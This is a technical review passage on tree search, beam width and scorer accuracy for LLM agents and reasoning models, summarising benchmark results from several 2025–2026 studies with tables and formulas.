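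In one task on a store-management site, the agent used the extra branches to try four plausible actions from the first page. The path that solved the task began with the third action. That path scored only 0.68, but it was still the best one when the budget ran out.

### Three branches or five, one step or several

Koh and colleagues tested different settings on a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks. GPT-4o without search solved 24.5% of these tasks, which were easier than the full set. With b and d at 5, success rose to 32.0% at c = 5 and to 37.0% at c = 20. They also varied b and d with c held at 20.

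*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same combinations on WebArena, again with GPT-4o. Its agent splits a task into subtasks, searches a tree for each, and records what it has tried on every page. The agent could take up to 10 steps per task.

| Depth d | Branching factor b | Nodes below the root in a full tree | Koh and colleagues, success | He and colleagues, success | He and colleagues, minutes per task |
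|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 1 | – | 24.5% | 23.9% | 8.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 26.0% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 32.0% | 31.5% | 10.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 31.5% | 30.9% | 10.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 35.0% | 33.7% | 11.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 155 | 35.5% | 34.4% | 11.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,905 | 37.0% | 35.8% | 12.4 |

Success rises with b and with d in both columns, but the evidence that five branches beat three is weak. In Koh and colleagues' subset, one task is worth half a point, and the 95% confidence interval around 37% extends about seven points either way. The last three rows differ by one to four tasks, and chance could produce even the six-point (12-task) gain from three branches to five at a depth of one. Only the 25-task gap between no search and the full search is clearly larger than the noise.

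The rows also differ in cost. A one-step tree with three branches has four states including its root, so a search of it cannot use a budget of 20. With five branches it has six. Part of the apparent benefit of a larger b may therefore come from examining more states. In fact, a search limited to five states in a tree five steps deep scored 32.0%, exactly as much as the one-step search with five branches, which examines six. (A one-step search also starts again after every action, so its total cost over a task is uncertain.)

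The column from He and colleagues covers many more tasks, but it is weaker supporting evidence than its size suggests. All its figures are within 1.3 points of Koh and colleagues', even though the two teams used different search methods and benchmarks. Sampling error alone would normally produce larger differences, and an independent repetition would be worth more than either column. The time measurements are still useful, with five branches taking 25% longer than three at a depth of one.

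Neither team tried a b above 5, so the table cannot show where extra branches stop paying.

### What a perfect scorer would add

Koh and colleagues also replaced the scorer on the same 200 tasks, leaving the rest of the search unchanged.

| Scorer | Success |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one rating per state | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, average of 20 ratings | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 ratings | 32.5% |
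| GPT-4o, average of 20 ratings | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

Averaging 20 ratings from GPT-4o instead of using one added 8.5 points, more than any single change to b or d in the table above. Averaging reduced the noise in the ratings without using a better model, and a search benefits less from its branches when the ratings are noisy.

The last row, where the benchmark's own check guides the search, bears on the other premises. This check never mistakes a failure for a success, yet the search still failed on 56.5% of the tasks. In those cases the search never reached a state that solved the task, either because the model never proposed the right actions or because the search ran out of states or steps first. A scorer that recognised partial progress perfectly might do better, since the benchmark's check returns 0 until the task is complete and so gives promising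 and useless pages the same score.

Koh and colleagues also tried best-of-N, a simpler method, with the same scorer. Its success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven runs. They estimate that five runs use about as much computation as tree search with c = 5, which reached 32.0%. The difference is at most a few tasks, so tree search had no clear advantage at this budget. With c = 20, tree search reached 37.0%, but it used more computation.

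The gains also depended on task length. On the full VisualWebArena benchmark, search raised success from 34.2% to 42.3% on easy tasks (those that take a person three actions or fewer), from 12.7% to 22.2% on medium tasks (four to nine actions), and from 10.2% to 14.9% on hard tasks (ten or more). Koh and colleagues think a search five steps deep suits medium tasks best, because easy tasks leave few chances for error and most hard tasks need more than the five actions the agent could take.

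*Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) reports a higher success rate than this method on VisualWebArena, also with GPT-4o, while using far fewer tokens.

### Tests with newer agents and models

No one appears to have repeated Koh and colleagues' grid of branching factor (b) and search depth (d) with a model released in 2026. The closest tests also differ from theirs in something besides the model.

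Dihan and colleagues also used GPT-4o, but they separated the effect of more proposals from the effect of backtracking, on 155 WebArena tasks. Their baseline agent, which proposes one action per step and checks that the page allows it before acting, solved 83 tasks. When the agent proposed several actions at each step and took the best-rated one, the average number of proposals per task rose from 8.7 to 24.1, and it solved 82. Merging equivalent actions brought the total to 84, and varying the prompt brought it to 85. Nearly tripling the number of proposals therefore produced no measurable improvement, even after they had dealt with duplicates.

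Adding plain tree search with backtracking lowered the total to 80 tasks. The total rose to 93 only after Dihan and colleagues added rules for choosing among candidates and a more careful way of returning to earlier pages. With 155 tasks, even that 13-task gain is uncertain. Checking that actions were possible had taken the single-action agent from 76 tasks to 83 while slightly reducing the number of proposals, so this improvement takes much less computation than branching.

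Tang and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of branching factor with recent models. They ran MCTS on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications, with models including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. They varied the maximum number of branches per node and kept the limit at 20 rounds. Success rose substantially from one branch to five and then levelled off. They conclude that the best action is usually among the model's five most probable.

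Another possible reason is that their program rejects duplicates, so a node with room for ten branches may still end up with four or five, and a larger nominal b would then change little. Both explanations lead to about the same choice of b but to different next improvements. If the model has already proposed the best action, the remaining failures come from scoring or from the budget. If it keeps proposing the same few actions, better ways of getting different ones might still help.

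A result from code editing is less favourable to branching. *VETR* (Ma, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent, using GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen3.8-27B, that edits a program until the 3D scene it draws matches a target image. The agent proposed either one or four edited programs per round. When it proposed four, a model compared the resulting pictures and chose a winner. Four candidates had no established advantage over one on five measures of how closely the final picture matched the target.

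Ma and colleagues also tested an older system that repeatedly looks at the picture and improves the scene. They found that its gain over a single attempt was much smaller than its developers had reported with GPT-4o, and that it sometimes did worse than a single attempt. They suggest that newer models write a better first program, which leaves less to correct. That system refines one program instead of branching, but the same reasoning would apply to b, because the second and third samples add less as p rises towards 1.

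The budget can also run out before any branch leads to a solution. *JevSpawn* includes a test of LATS with a limit of 300 seconds per task. On seven of the eight tasks, LATS used almost all of that time and scored at or close to zero. On the other task, which asks for a path described in ordinary language, it finished in 131 seconds on average and succeeded 84% of the time, less often than four of the six other published agents.

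## Beam width: how many partial runs to keep

A larger branching factor b gives the scorer more actions to choose from, while a larger beam width k gives the search more partial runs to fall back on when the scorer ranks them wrongly. In the WebShop example, the search dropped the page from the right query with k = 2 but kept it with k = 3.

Beam search makes a cut like this after every step, and at least one run on a correct path has to survive every cut. In a ten-step task, the search can drop all such runs at any of ten cuts.

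### The chance of surviving every cut

Qu, Qin and colleagues, in *Calibrate Once, Choose the Beam*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, estimate the chance that a right path survives as

A_k ≈ [1 − (1 − p)^k]^L

Here p is the probability that a run the scorer keeps is on a right path, and L is the number of steps. Unlike the p in the branching formulas, which was the chance that one sampled action is right, this p also depends on how well the scorer chooses. All k runs are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This has to happen at every step, so that probability is raised to the power L.

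The table gives the estimate for a few values of p and L, and the number of model calls a ten-step beam search makes at b = 4.

| k | Calls, ten steps | p = 0.7, L = 10 | p = 0.7, L = 20 | p = 0.5, L = 10 | p = 0.9, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 2 | 152 | 39% | 15% | 6% | 90% |
| 3 | 224 | 76% | 58% | 26% | 99% |
| 4 | 296 | 92% | 85% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 368 | 98% | 95% | 73% | almost 100% |

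At p = 0.7, keeping two runs instead of one makes survival about fourteen times as likely and almost doubles the number of calls. Adding a fifth run raises the chance of survival by six percentage points and takes another 72 calls. Improving the scorer helps more than adding runs. Keeping two runs at p = 0.9 gives about the same chance of survival as keeping four at p = 0.7, with roughly half the calls.

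Longer tasks need surprisingly few extra runs. To reach a survival chance of τ, the search needs

k ≥ ln(1 − τ^(1/L)) / ln(1 − p)

and for large L this grows with the logarithm of L. With p = 0.7 and a target of 95%, ten steps need five runs and a hundred steps need seven.

Qu and colleagues propose measuring p once, before deploying the agent, and using the formula to set the width. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, judge 160 possible next moves in 24 mazes with known answers, and found p = 0.816. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, had p = 0.755. For a 95% target, they calculated a recommended width of three or four. Under the formula, the width also depends on the number of steps. At p = 0.816, three runs are enough for up to eight steps. At p = 0.755, three runs are enough for only three steps, and four runs are enough for up to fourteen.

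With k = 3 and the same model proposing and scoring, the search solved 98 of 100 small mazes in 14.4 seconds per maze. A majority vote among ten independent attempts solved 9, in 17.7 seconds per maze. When the mazes were drawn as pictures, the search solved 40 of 50 and the majority vote solved 1.

This compares search with no search, so it doesn't isolate what the second and third runs added. A majority vote is also a poor way to find a path that only a few attempts find. In these puzzles, trying a move uses no resources and does no harm, which isn't true of most environments where agents work.

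### Runs that fail together

The formula treats the k runs as independent, but errors can be correlated in two ways. Qu and colleagues point out that the estimate is too low if a run that has been right so far is more likely to be right at the next step. The estimate is too high if the runs in the beam at one step tend to be right or wrong together.

Beam search makes that kind of failure more likely. Children of the same parent share its whole history, so a scorer that rates one of them highly will probably rate the others highly too. With k = 3, the best three of twelve candidates may well be children of one run. If that run took a wrong turn two steps ago, all three are wrong, and the search is no better protected than if it had kept only one.

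As a rough calculation, suppose that at one step in five, all the runs in the beam are near-copies that succeed or fail together. The chance of keeping a right run is then only p, however large k is. With p = 0.7 and k = 4, the average chance per step falls from 0.992 to 0.934, and the chance of still having a right run after ten steps falls from 92% to about 50%. Even unlimited width couldn't raise it above 54%.

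Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, measured how similar partial runs that branch from the same point are in text reasoning. They ran a beam search of width 20 with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and sampled several continuations from each partial solution. They compared the continuations using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Most pairs that started from the same partial solution had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

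Two solutions to the same problem would look similar anyway, so that figure alone is weak evidence. The more alike the continuations were, the fewer different final answers they reached (rank correlation about −0.5), which is stronger evidence.

Huang and colleagues then narrowed the search where the candidates at a step resembled one another, keeping only two of them and trying two next steps from each, instead of the usual four. On 500 harder maths problems, this cut the tokens per problem from 11,900 to 8,270, while accuracy fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. Most of the omitted branches apparently did little to improve accuracy.

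The evidence for agents is less reassuring. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) tested beam search on agents that answer questions by querying a database (WikiSQL and WikiTQ) or a large collection of linked facts (KGQA). Each expansion sampled three actions. Claude Haiku 3.5 proposed the database queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the KGQA queries, and Sonnet scored both.

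| Benchmark | Questions | Single run | Beam search | Beam search, each candidate sees earlier siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 51 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| WikiTQ | 49 | 28.6% | 26.5% | 30.6% |
| KGQA | 69 | 13.0% | 7.2% | 27.5% |

Beam search did worse than a single run on all three. Li and Tao found that sibling candidates were often the same query, or the same apology for not finding an answer, which left the scorer with no distinct options. Duplicates alone would only have reduced beam search to the level of a single run, so something else must have made it worse. The candidates were sampled at a higher temperature than the single run, and the scorer may have given some of the worse ones higher scores.

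The KGQA result is worse than it looks, because Li and Tao built that test set from 60 questions that the single run had failed and nine that it had solved. Almost any other method should have solved more than nine, but beam search solved five.

The last column shows a remedy that needs no extra model calls. The program samples the three candidates one after another instead of all at once, and each time shows the model what the earlier siblings tried and what came back. The user waits longer because the candidates can't run in parallel. On KGQA, sampling in sequence raised the number of correct answers from 5 to 19, the only one of the three gains clearly larger than chance. Under MCTS, the same change made no difference on the database questions, probably because MCTS already returns to a node several times and tries something different.

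### Twelve candidates, arranged differently

For a given number of candidates per step, a search can keep many runs and try few actions from each, or the reverse. Suppose every step, including the first, produces twelve candidates. Over ten steps the model proposes 120 actions and the program executes all of them in the environment, whether the search keeps k = 4 runs and tries b = 3 actions from each or keeps k = 2 runs and tries b = 6. Scoring the 120 resulting states brings the total to 240 model calls.

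At one end, with k = 12 and b = 1, twelve separate runs each take one action per step. No runs are cut, so this is best-of-12. The program scores only the finished runs, which reduces the total to 132 calls. At the other end, with k = 1 and b = 12, the search tries twelve actions at every step and keeps the best one.

These two extremes make different mistakes. Best-of-12 never replaces a run that has gone wrong. If each sampled action is right 70% of the time, a run gets all ten steps right with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and at least one of twelve runs does so 29% of the time. However, best-of-12 can't lose a good run to a scoring mistake halfway through, because the scorer judges only finished runs, where success or failure is easiest to see.

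With k = 1 and b = 12, a right action is almost always among the candidates, so the outcome depends on the scorer, because a single wrong choice ends the only run. If the scorer picks a right action 95% of the time at each step, the search succeeds 60% of the time. The success rate falls to 35% if the scorer is right 90% of the time, and to 11% if it is right 80% of the time. A scorer that picked at random would do no better than a single run without search, and would use 24 times as many calls.

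In this example the two ends do equally well when the scorer is right at about 88% of steps, assuming it never misjudges a finished run. A search in between, such as k = 3 and b = 4, can replace a run that has gone wrong and can also keep the right run when the scorer ranks it second or third.

The worst case for k = 1 is an action that looks good now but causes a failure later. *TSR* has an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The box has to go down and then right. Pushing it right immediately looks like progress, but it makes the puzzle unsolvable because the box ends up against a wall and the player can't get above it to push it down. A scorer that rewards visible progress would choose that push however many candidates it compared. If the search kept a second run, that run might still be able to solve the puzzle.

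Xu and colleagues tested several combinations of k and b in beam search with Qwen3-14B, on text reasoning problems in maths, logic and coding. With k = 2, raising b from 1 to 2 increased average accuracy from 35.8% to 39.5%. Raising k to 4 then increased it to 41.3%, but raising b to 4 as well lowered it slightly to 40.7%. Each of these changes more than doubled the number of tokens the model generated.

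### One run or two in three environments

*TSR* directly tests the split between k and b with agents that act in an environment. The runs in the beam share a total of M candidates per step, with more going to higher-scored runs. Changing k while holding M fixed therefore changes how many runs share the candidates, but not the total number of candidates.

In this test, Qwen2.5-3B learned from the runs that the beam search selected, then attempted 256 new tasks without search. The success rates measure how good those runs were as training data, which is related to but not the same as how well an agent would do with search.

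The three environments were Sokoban, a reduced version of WebShop, and FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid and moves as intended only a third of the time. In Sokoban, the scorer was the game's own reward. In WebShop, the score depended on milestones, such as reaching a product page, and on words shared with the request. In FrozenLake, it depended on the distance to the goal and on avoiding holes.

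| Candidates per step | Beam width k | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | – | 43.7% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 50.6% | 58.9% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 53.1% | 59.5% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 51.4% | 59.6% | 84.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 52.3% | 60.7% | 85.3% |
| 6 | 1 | 51.8% | 59.9% | 84.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 53.4% | 61.5% | 85.9% |

The smallest search, with two candidates and one run kept, adds 7 to 13 points, which is most of the gain. Keeping a second run adds 1.1 points on average, about as much as results vary between repeated training runs. This gain is probably real, since k = 2 came out ahead in 14 of 15 comparisons when we include a smaller model. Going from four candidates to six adds about half as much again, for 50% more actions.

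Independent runs helped much less than beam search for the same effort. Doubling the number of complete runs and keeping the best half by score raised the Sokoban result from 43.7% to 47.7%. The standard beam search, with four candidates and k = 2, takes the same effort by that measure and reached 52.3%. On WebShop, independent runs reached 73.3% and beam search reached 85.3%.

A larger k has another advantage in training, which can use every surviving run. A search with k = 2 produces two useful runs from the candidates that would yield one at k = 1. An agent doing a task for a user, such as buying a set of blackout shades, needs only one run.

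Very wide beams made training worse. On FrozenLake, success stayed near 61% for widths up to 10, then fell to 53.8% at a width of 20 and 45.1% at 30, below the result without any search. Wider beams select runs that are less like what the model would do unaided, and the training method can't learn well from behaviour so far from the model's own. This problem doesn't apply when an agent searches during a task, where noise in the scorer limits beam width instead.

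### Limiting the width without discarding runs

Beam search pays for its low cost with cuts that it can't undo. MCTS can go back, but its tree grows so fast that it often spends its budget near the root. Xu and colleagues designed Width-Limited Tree Search to avoid both problems. It sets a maximum number of nodes, W, for each layer of the tree, where a layer is all the nodes at the same depth. Each round works as follows:

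1. The program finds the deepest layer that already has W nodes. If no layer is full, it uses the root.
2. Only nodes in that layer or deeper ones are eligible for expansion. Every layer below it has room, so a new child can never exceed the limit.
3. Among the eligible nodes, the program picks the one with the highest value under a rule like UCT.
4. The model writes one next step from that node, and the scorer rates the result.
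5. The program uses the new score to update the averages of all the nodes above. A finished answer goes into a separate pool, and anything else joins the next layer.

The search ends when the pool holds enough answers, 16 in the main experiments, and returns the one with the highest score.

In the shopping task with W = 2, the model writes two queries, one after the other. These fill the first layer, so the search can't try a third query. The program expands the first query and reaches a product. If that product scores badly, the program can go back and expand the second query, which beam search couldn't do if it had dropped that query. The second query's product fills the second layer and closes the first, so the search can't try another product from either query.

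The search can therefore go back only until a deeper layer fills up. Places in a layer also go to whatever the model writes first, regardless of quality. Beam search samples more candidates than it needs and keeps the best, while this method keeps everything it generates and relies on choosing well where to continue. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that poor early steps may take up places in a layer before the search has enough evidence against them.

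A fixed beam width W makes the size of the tree predictable. With D layers and N finished answers, the tree has at most W·D + N nodes. For W = 8, ten layers and 16 answers, that is 96 nodes. An eleventh layer would add at most eight more, compared with more than four million in a full tree with b = 4.

Xu and colleagues added two options that they used in their main results. Once the search finishes an answer, it can delete the other nodes that grew from the same early step, which frees their places for different approaches. It can also stop early when two finished answers agree. Deletion raises the maximum for the example from 96 nodes to 1,376, because every finished answer can reopen places in every layer. The maximum still grows in proportion to depth.

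All of the tests were on text reasoning, where backtracking takes little compute. They used Llama-3.1-8B and a separately trained scorer, and the results are averages over three sets of maths problems and one set of short programs. Every method had a target of 16 complete answers.

| Method | Correct | Tokens generated (thousands) | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 39.62% | – | – |
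| Best-of-N | 54.25% | 15.1 | 1.2 |
| Beam search | 56.93% | 10.4 | 2.7 |
| MCTS | 56.14% | 65.1 | 15.6 |
| Width-Limited Tree Search | 62.40% | 21.3 | 8.3 |

MCTS used six times as many tokens as beam search and was slightly less accurate. Width-Limited Tree Search was the most accurate, but it used twice as many tokens as beam search and took three times as long because it expands one node at a time. The token counts include only the proposing model's output, not the scorer's work.

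Xu and colleagues therefore ran a comparison at similar token use, this time with Qwen3-14B on competition maths, logic puzzles and programming problems. The basic version in the table has neither deletion nor early stopping.

| Method | Correct | Tokens generated (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 39.39% | 22.1 |
| Beam search, k = 4, b = 2 | 41.28% | 20.8 |
| MCTS | 38.72% | 32.9 |
| Width-Limited Tree Search, basic | 41.70% | 20.9 |
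| Width-Limited Tree Search, full | 45.73% | 29.7 |

At equal token use, the basic method, which limits the width but allows some backtracking, beat ordinary beam search by 0.4 points, too little to count as a difference. The full version used 43% more tokens and gained 4.5 points. Extra tokens alone wouldn't explain the gain, because a beam search with more than twice the tokens did no better than the one in the table.

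Most of the improvement came from deletion. When Xu and colleagues added it on its own, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.9%, but token use doubled. Early stopping then cut token use by about a third. This fits the evidence on near-copies that a search gains more from making its runs different than from being able to go back to similar ones.

Xu and colleagues also report that on one year's competition problems, 59 of 60 correct solutions came after the search had returned to an earlier step at least once. This is weak evidence that returning was necessary, because a tree search would do so on most problems anyway. Ten of the 60 came after the search had already finished a wrong answer, which is stronger evidence, although a beam with several finished runs can also contain both a wrong answer and a right one.

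### What a guarantee for beam search requires

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) proves how much sampling beam search needs when a model writes text one token at a time. (This is a different team from the one behind *Branch-and-Browse*.) The search samples b next tokens from each of k partial answers and uses the samples to estimate how probable each token is. It then keeps the k partial answers that are most probable under the model. A separate scorer rates only the finished answers.

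The proof assumes that there is a single best answer, that the scorer scores it nearly correctly, and that the scorer's average squared error is small over the answers the model would normally write. The scorer may still be badly wrong about some unusual answers.

The assumption about prefixes, or partial answers, is much stronger. At every length t, the right prefix must be at least e^(κt) times as probable as any other prefix of that length, where κ is positive. With κ = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 after ten tokens and about 150 after fifty.

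This applies even to a rival that differs only in its last token, so the right token must always be the model's most probable choice after the right prefix. If the program could read the exact probabilities, it could find the answer without a beam by taking the most probable token at each step. The proof is difficult because the program must estimate the probabilities from samples, and a token that appears by luck can look more probable than it is.

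A search that uses the model's own probabilities to decide what to keep needs some assumption of this kind. He and colleagues constructed a case without the gap in which a search with k = 1 loses the best answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it takes. The right query for the blackout shades can be lost in the same way, because its page scored lowest at the first step.

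With the gap in place, the proof also bounds how often the search drops the right prefix. The version of beam search that it covers first discards tokens that appeared too rarely in the samples. In the notation used here, the chance of losing the right prefix at a cut is at most

(2C / k) · e^(−κ²b / 48C)

where C is one divided by the probability of the right token at the step where that probability is lowest. A token with a 2% chance gives C = 50. Doubling k halves this bound, while b appears in the exponent and eventually matters far more. But the constants are enormous. With C = 50 and κ = 0.5, the theorem applies only from about 44,000 samples per prefix, and even with C = 2 and κ = 1 it needs 192. The result describes how the requirement grows and is no help in choosing k for an agent whose every sample is an action on a website.

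The rate at which the required beam width grows with answer length is still informative about long tasks. The known guarantees for best-of-N depend on the probability of writing the whole answer in one attempt, which is one in 1,024 if the right token has a 50% chance at each of ten steps. The required beam width depends on the probability of getting the hardest single step right, which is one in two here, and it increases only polynomially with length.

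However, the bound on the final loss also includes twice the scorer's typical error multiplied by the square root of that same 1,024, and neither k nor b reduces this term. On a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1, a typical error of 0.01 could therefore increase the loss by up to 0.64.

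## Scorer accuracy: when wider search picks worse answers

Each extra candidate makes a search more likely to include the right action, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the scorer overrates. As the number of wrong candidates grows, the highest score among them tends to rise, while the right candidate's score stays about the same.

Suppose the page from the right query for the blackout shades should score 0.6, every other page should score 0.5, and the scorer is typically off by about 0.1 in either direction. With one wrong page in the comparison, the right page scores higher about three times in four. With three wrong pages, the highest wrong score averages 0.58, just below the right page's average of 0.6. With fifteen, the highest wrong score averages 0.67, and the right page usually loses.

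### How many candidates a scorer can handle

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, turn this effect into a limit on the number of candidates. Their argument covers one step of beam search:

1. Each of n candidates gets a score equal to its true quality plus random noise. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and is independent for each candidate.
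2. One candidate is right. The other n − 1 are wrong, and their true quality is lower by Δ.
3. The right candidate's score is a single draw, so on average it equals that candidate's true quality.
4. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores is biased upwards. The share of draws that land more than z standard deviations above the average is roughly e^(−z²/2). Among n − 1 draws, we can expect about one above the level where (n − 1) · e^(−z²/2) = 1, which is z = √(2 ln(n − 1)). The bias is therefore about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)).
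5. The right candidate has the higher average score only if Δ > σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Only the ratio Δ/σ matters, which is the quality gap in units of noise. Dalal and colleagues set b equal to k, so each step has k² candidates and the largest useful beam width is the square root of n, rounded down. The table also gives two probabilities derived from the same assumptions.

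| Δ/σ | Right candidate outscores one wrong one | Largest useful pool n | Beam width k (with b = k) | Right candidate scores highest of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 2.6 | 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 92% | 8.4 | 2 | 59% |
| 2.33 | 95% | 16 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 98% | 91 | 9 | 87% |

The pool grows extremely fast with the ratio, so a small improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. Averaging several ratings of each state is one way to improve it. Averaging m independent ratings divides σ by √m, so four ratings raise a ratio of 1 to 2, and nine raise it to 3, which is enough for 91 candidates instead of two or three. This may be why averaging 20 ratings helped Koh and colleagues so much. However, averaging reduces only random error, so it doesn't help when the model overrates the same page every time.

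### The same beam search with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues tested the idea on text reasoning, with 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including maths, medicine and logic. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote the reasoning steps. The beam width, k, ran from 1 to 4. At k = 1, the model wrote one step at a time with no selection.

One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it. The search preferred text with lower perplexity, which takes almost no extra computation to calculate. The other scorer was Math-Shepherd, a separately trained 7B reward model that estimates the probability that the latest step is correct.

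| Model | Scorer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen | Reward model | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama | Reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | Reward model | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

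With perplexity as the scorer, wider search left Qwen's results unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the reward model, all three improved, by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. More than half of each gain came from increasing k to 2. On a ten-step problem with a separate scoring call for each candidate, k = 2 takes 76 calls, compared with 296 at k = 4.

The gains are better established than the losses. Llama's result at k = 4 with perplexity has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the 5.4-point drop could be partly chance. But both Llama and Mistral had their worst result at the widest setting, which would be surprising if width made no difference.

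The experiment doesn't test the formula. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that Δ and σ are not directly observable, and they didn't estimate either one for their two scorers. They inferred that the reward model's ratio may be at least 2.33 because a width of 4 helped, and the formula allows that width only at a ratio of 2.33 or more. According to the table, a reward model with a ratio of 2.33 would rank a right step above a wrong one 95% of the time, which they could have checked.

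The range of widths is also narrow. The experiments stopped at k = 4 because a single subject with one random seed took about a week on one GPU at that width. With the reward model, all three models did best at the widest setting, so the results don't show at what width a good scorer stops helping, or whether it ever does.

### Why a wider search can do worse than a single run

Dalal and colleagues call their limit pessimistic for two reasons. The formula counts a failure whenever a single wrong candidate outscores the right one, but beam search keeps k candidates, so it drops the right one only when at least k wrong ones outscore it. The formula also assumes only one candidate is right, while a real pool often has several right ones.

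The approximation in step 4 also makes the estimate more pessimistic. For fifteen wrong candidates, it gives a bias of 2.33σ, while the more exact expression that Dalal and colleagues also derive gives about 1.8σ. With that expression, a scorer with a ratio of 2.33 could handle a pool of about 60 candidates instead of 16.

The assumptions Dalal and colleagues make also don't imply their conclusion that search beyond the limit should do worse than a single run. Beyond the limit, the best wrong candidate does have a higher average score than the right one. But at a ratio of 1, where a pool of 16 is six times the limit, the right candidate still scores highest 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. When all the noise is equal, a higher score is always better evidence that a candidate is right. If every sample also has the same chance of being right, adding samples can never lower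 the chance that the top-scored one is right.

A wider search does worse when the scorer overrates some wrong answers much more than others. Suppose a model is right half the time. Another 45% of its answers are wrong in ways the scorer always notices, and 5% are wrong but so polished that the scorer rates them above everything else. A search that samples n answers succeeds if at least one is right and none is a polished wrong one. The probability of this is 0.95^n − 0.45^n, which is 50% for one answer, 77% for four and 44% for sixteen. The scorer in this example ranks a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time, so average accuracy alone is not enough to detect the problem.

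Perplexity is likely to make errors of this kind because fluent text scores well whether or not it is correct. In one biology question that Dalal and colleagues traced, the search chose a path to the wrong answer (score −3.0405) over a path to the right one (−3.0496). In 25 cases where a single run was right and a search with k = 4 was wrong, the wrong path always had the better score. A search that looks for high scores will usually find higher ones than a single run does, so this result is weaker evidence against perplexity than it may seem.

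One recommendation for choosing a width is to compare k = 2 with k = 1 on a small set of problems and check how far apart the top two scores usually are. With perplexity as the scorer, this gap was below 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections in biology. A small gap can mean that the scorer can't distinguish the candidates, or that the candidates are nearly identical and the choice doesn't matter. Comparing k = 2 with k = 1 avoids this ambiguity because it measures success directly.

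### Agents often find the right answer and choose another

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance agents lose when choosing among attempts. They combined 496 tasks from seven benchmarks and gave every agent the same 301 tools for every task. Five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made up to four complete, independent runs at each task, as in best-of-N.

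In the pairwise method, the model that did the task reads two runs, keeps the one it judges better, compares that with the next run, and so on. The voting method picks the most common answer. The table shows results averaged over the five models.

| Tasks | One run | At least one of four runs is right | Vote among four | Pairwise choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 25.1% | 24.2% |
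| Coding | 16.8% | 30.0% | – | 25.2% |
| Reasoning over long documents | 38.0% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 42.7% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 66.4% | – | 52.2% |

Running an agent four times instead of once raised the chance that at least one answer was right by 10 to 21 percentage points. Choosing among the four answers by pairwise comparison captured about half of that gain on web search, less than a quarter on reasoning, and none on tool use. In 5 of the 20 combinations of model and task type, choosing among four runs did worse than a single run. The largest drop was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on tool use, from 52.7% to 44.0%. Some of the other drops amount to only a couple of tasks.

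The voting column has two gaps because Li and colleagues used the benchmarks' own grading for coding and tool use, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. They counted how many runs passed on coding and about half of the tool-use tasks, and averaged the runs' scores on the remaining tool-use tasks. On the other two types of task, a simple vote did better than having the model read and compare whole runs.

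A stronger judge didn't help. When GPT-5 judged the runs one at a time, it recognised only about a third of the correct runs on web search. Li and colleagues suggest models are better at judging their own work because it follows familiar patterns. They also tried 8 and 16 runs with two of the models, on coding and tool use, and there was still a gap between how often the runs included a correct answer and how often one was chosen.

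A small trained selector may do better than a large general judge. *TRACE* (2026) uses a compact model that compares a search agent's runs, partly by the documents they share, and picks one. Its accuracy averaged 78.6% on three benchmarks, 3.1 points above a majority vote. In five of six settings it was at least as accurate as every alternative, including one in which Qwen3-32B read all the runs and wrote a new answer.

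### Checking can be cheaper than finding

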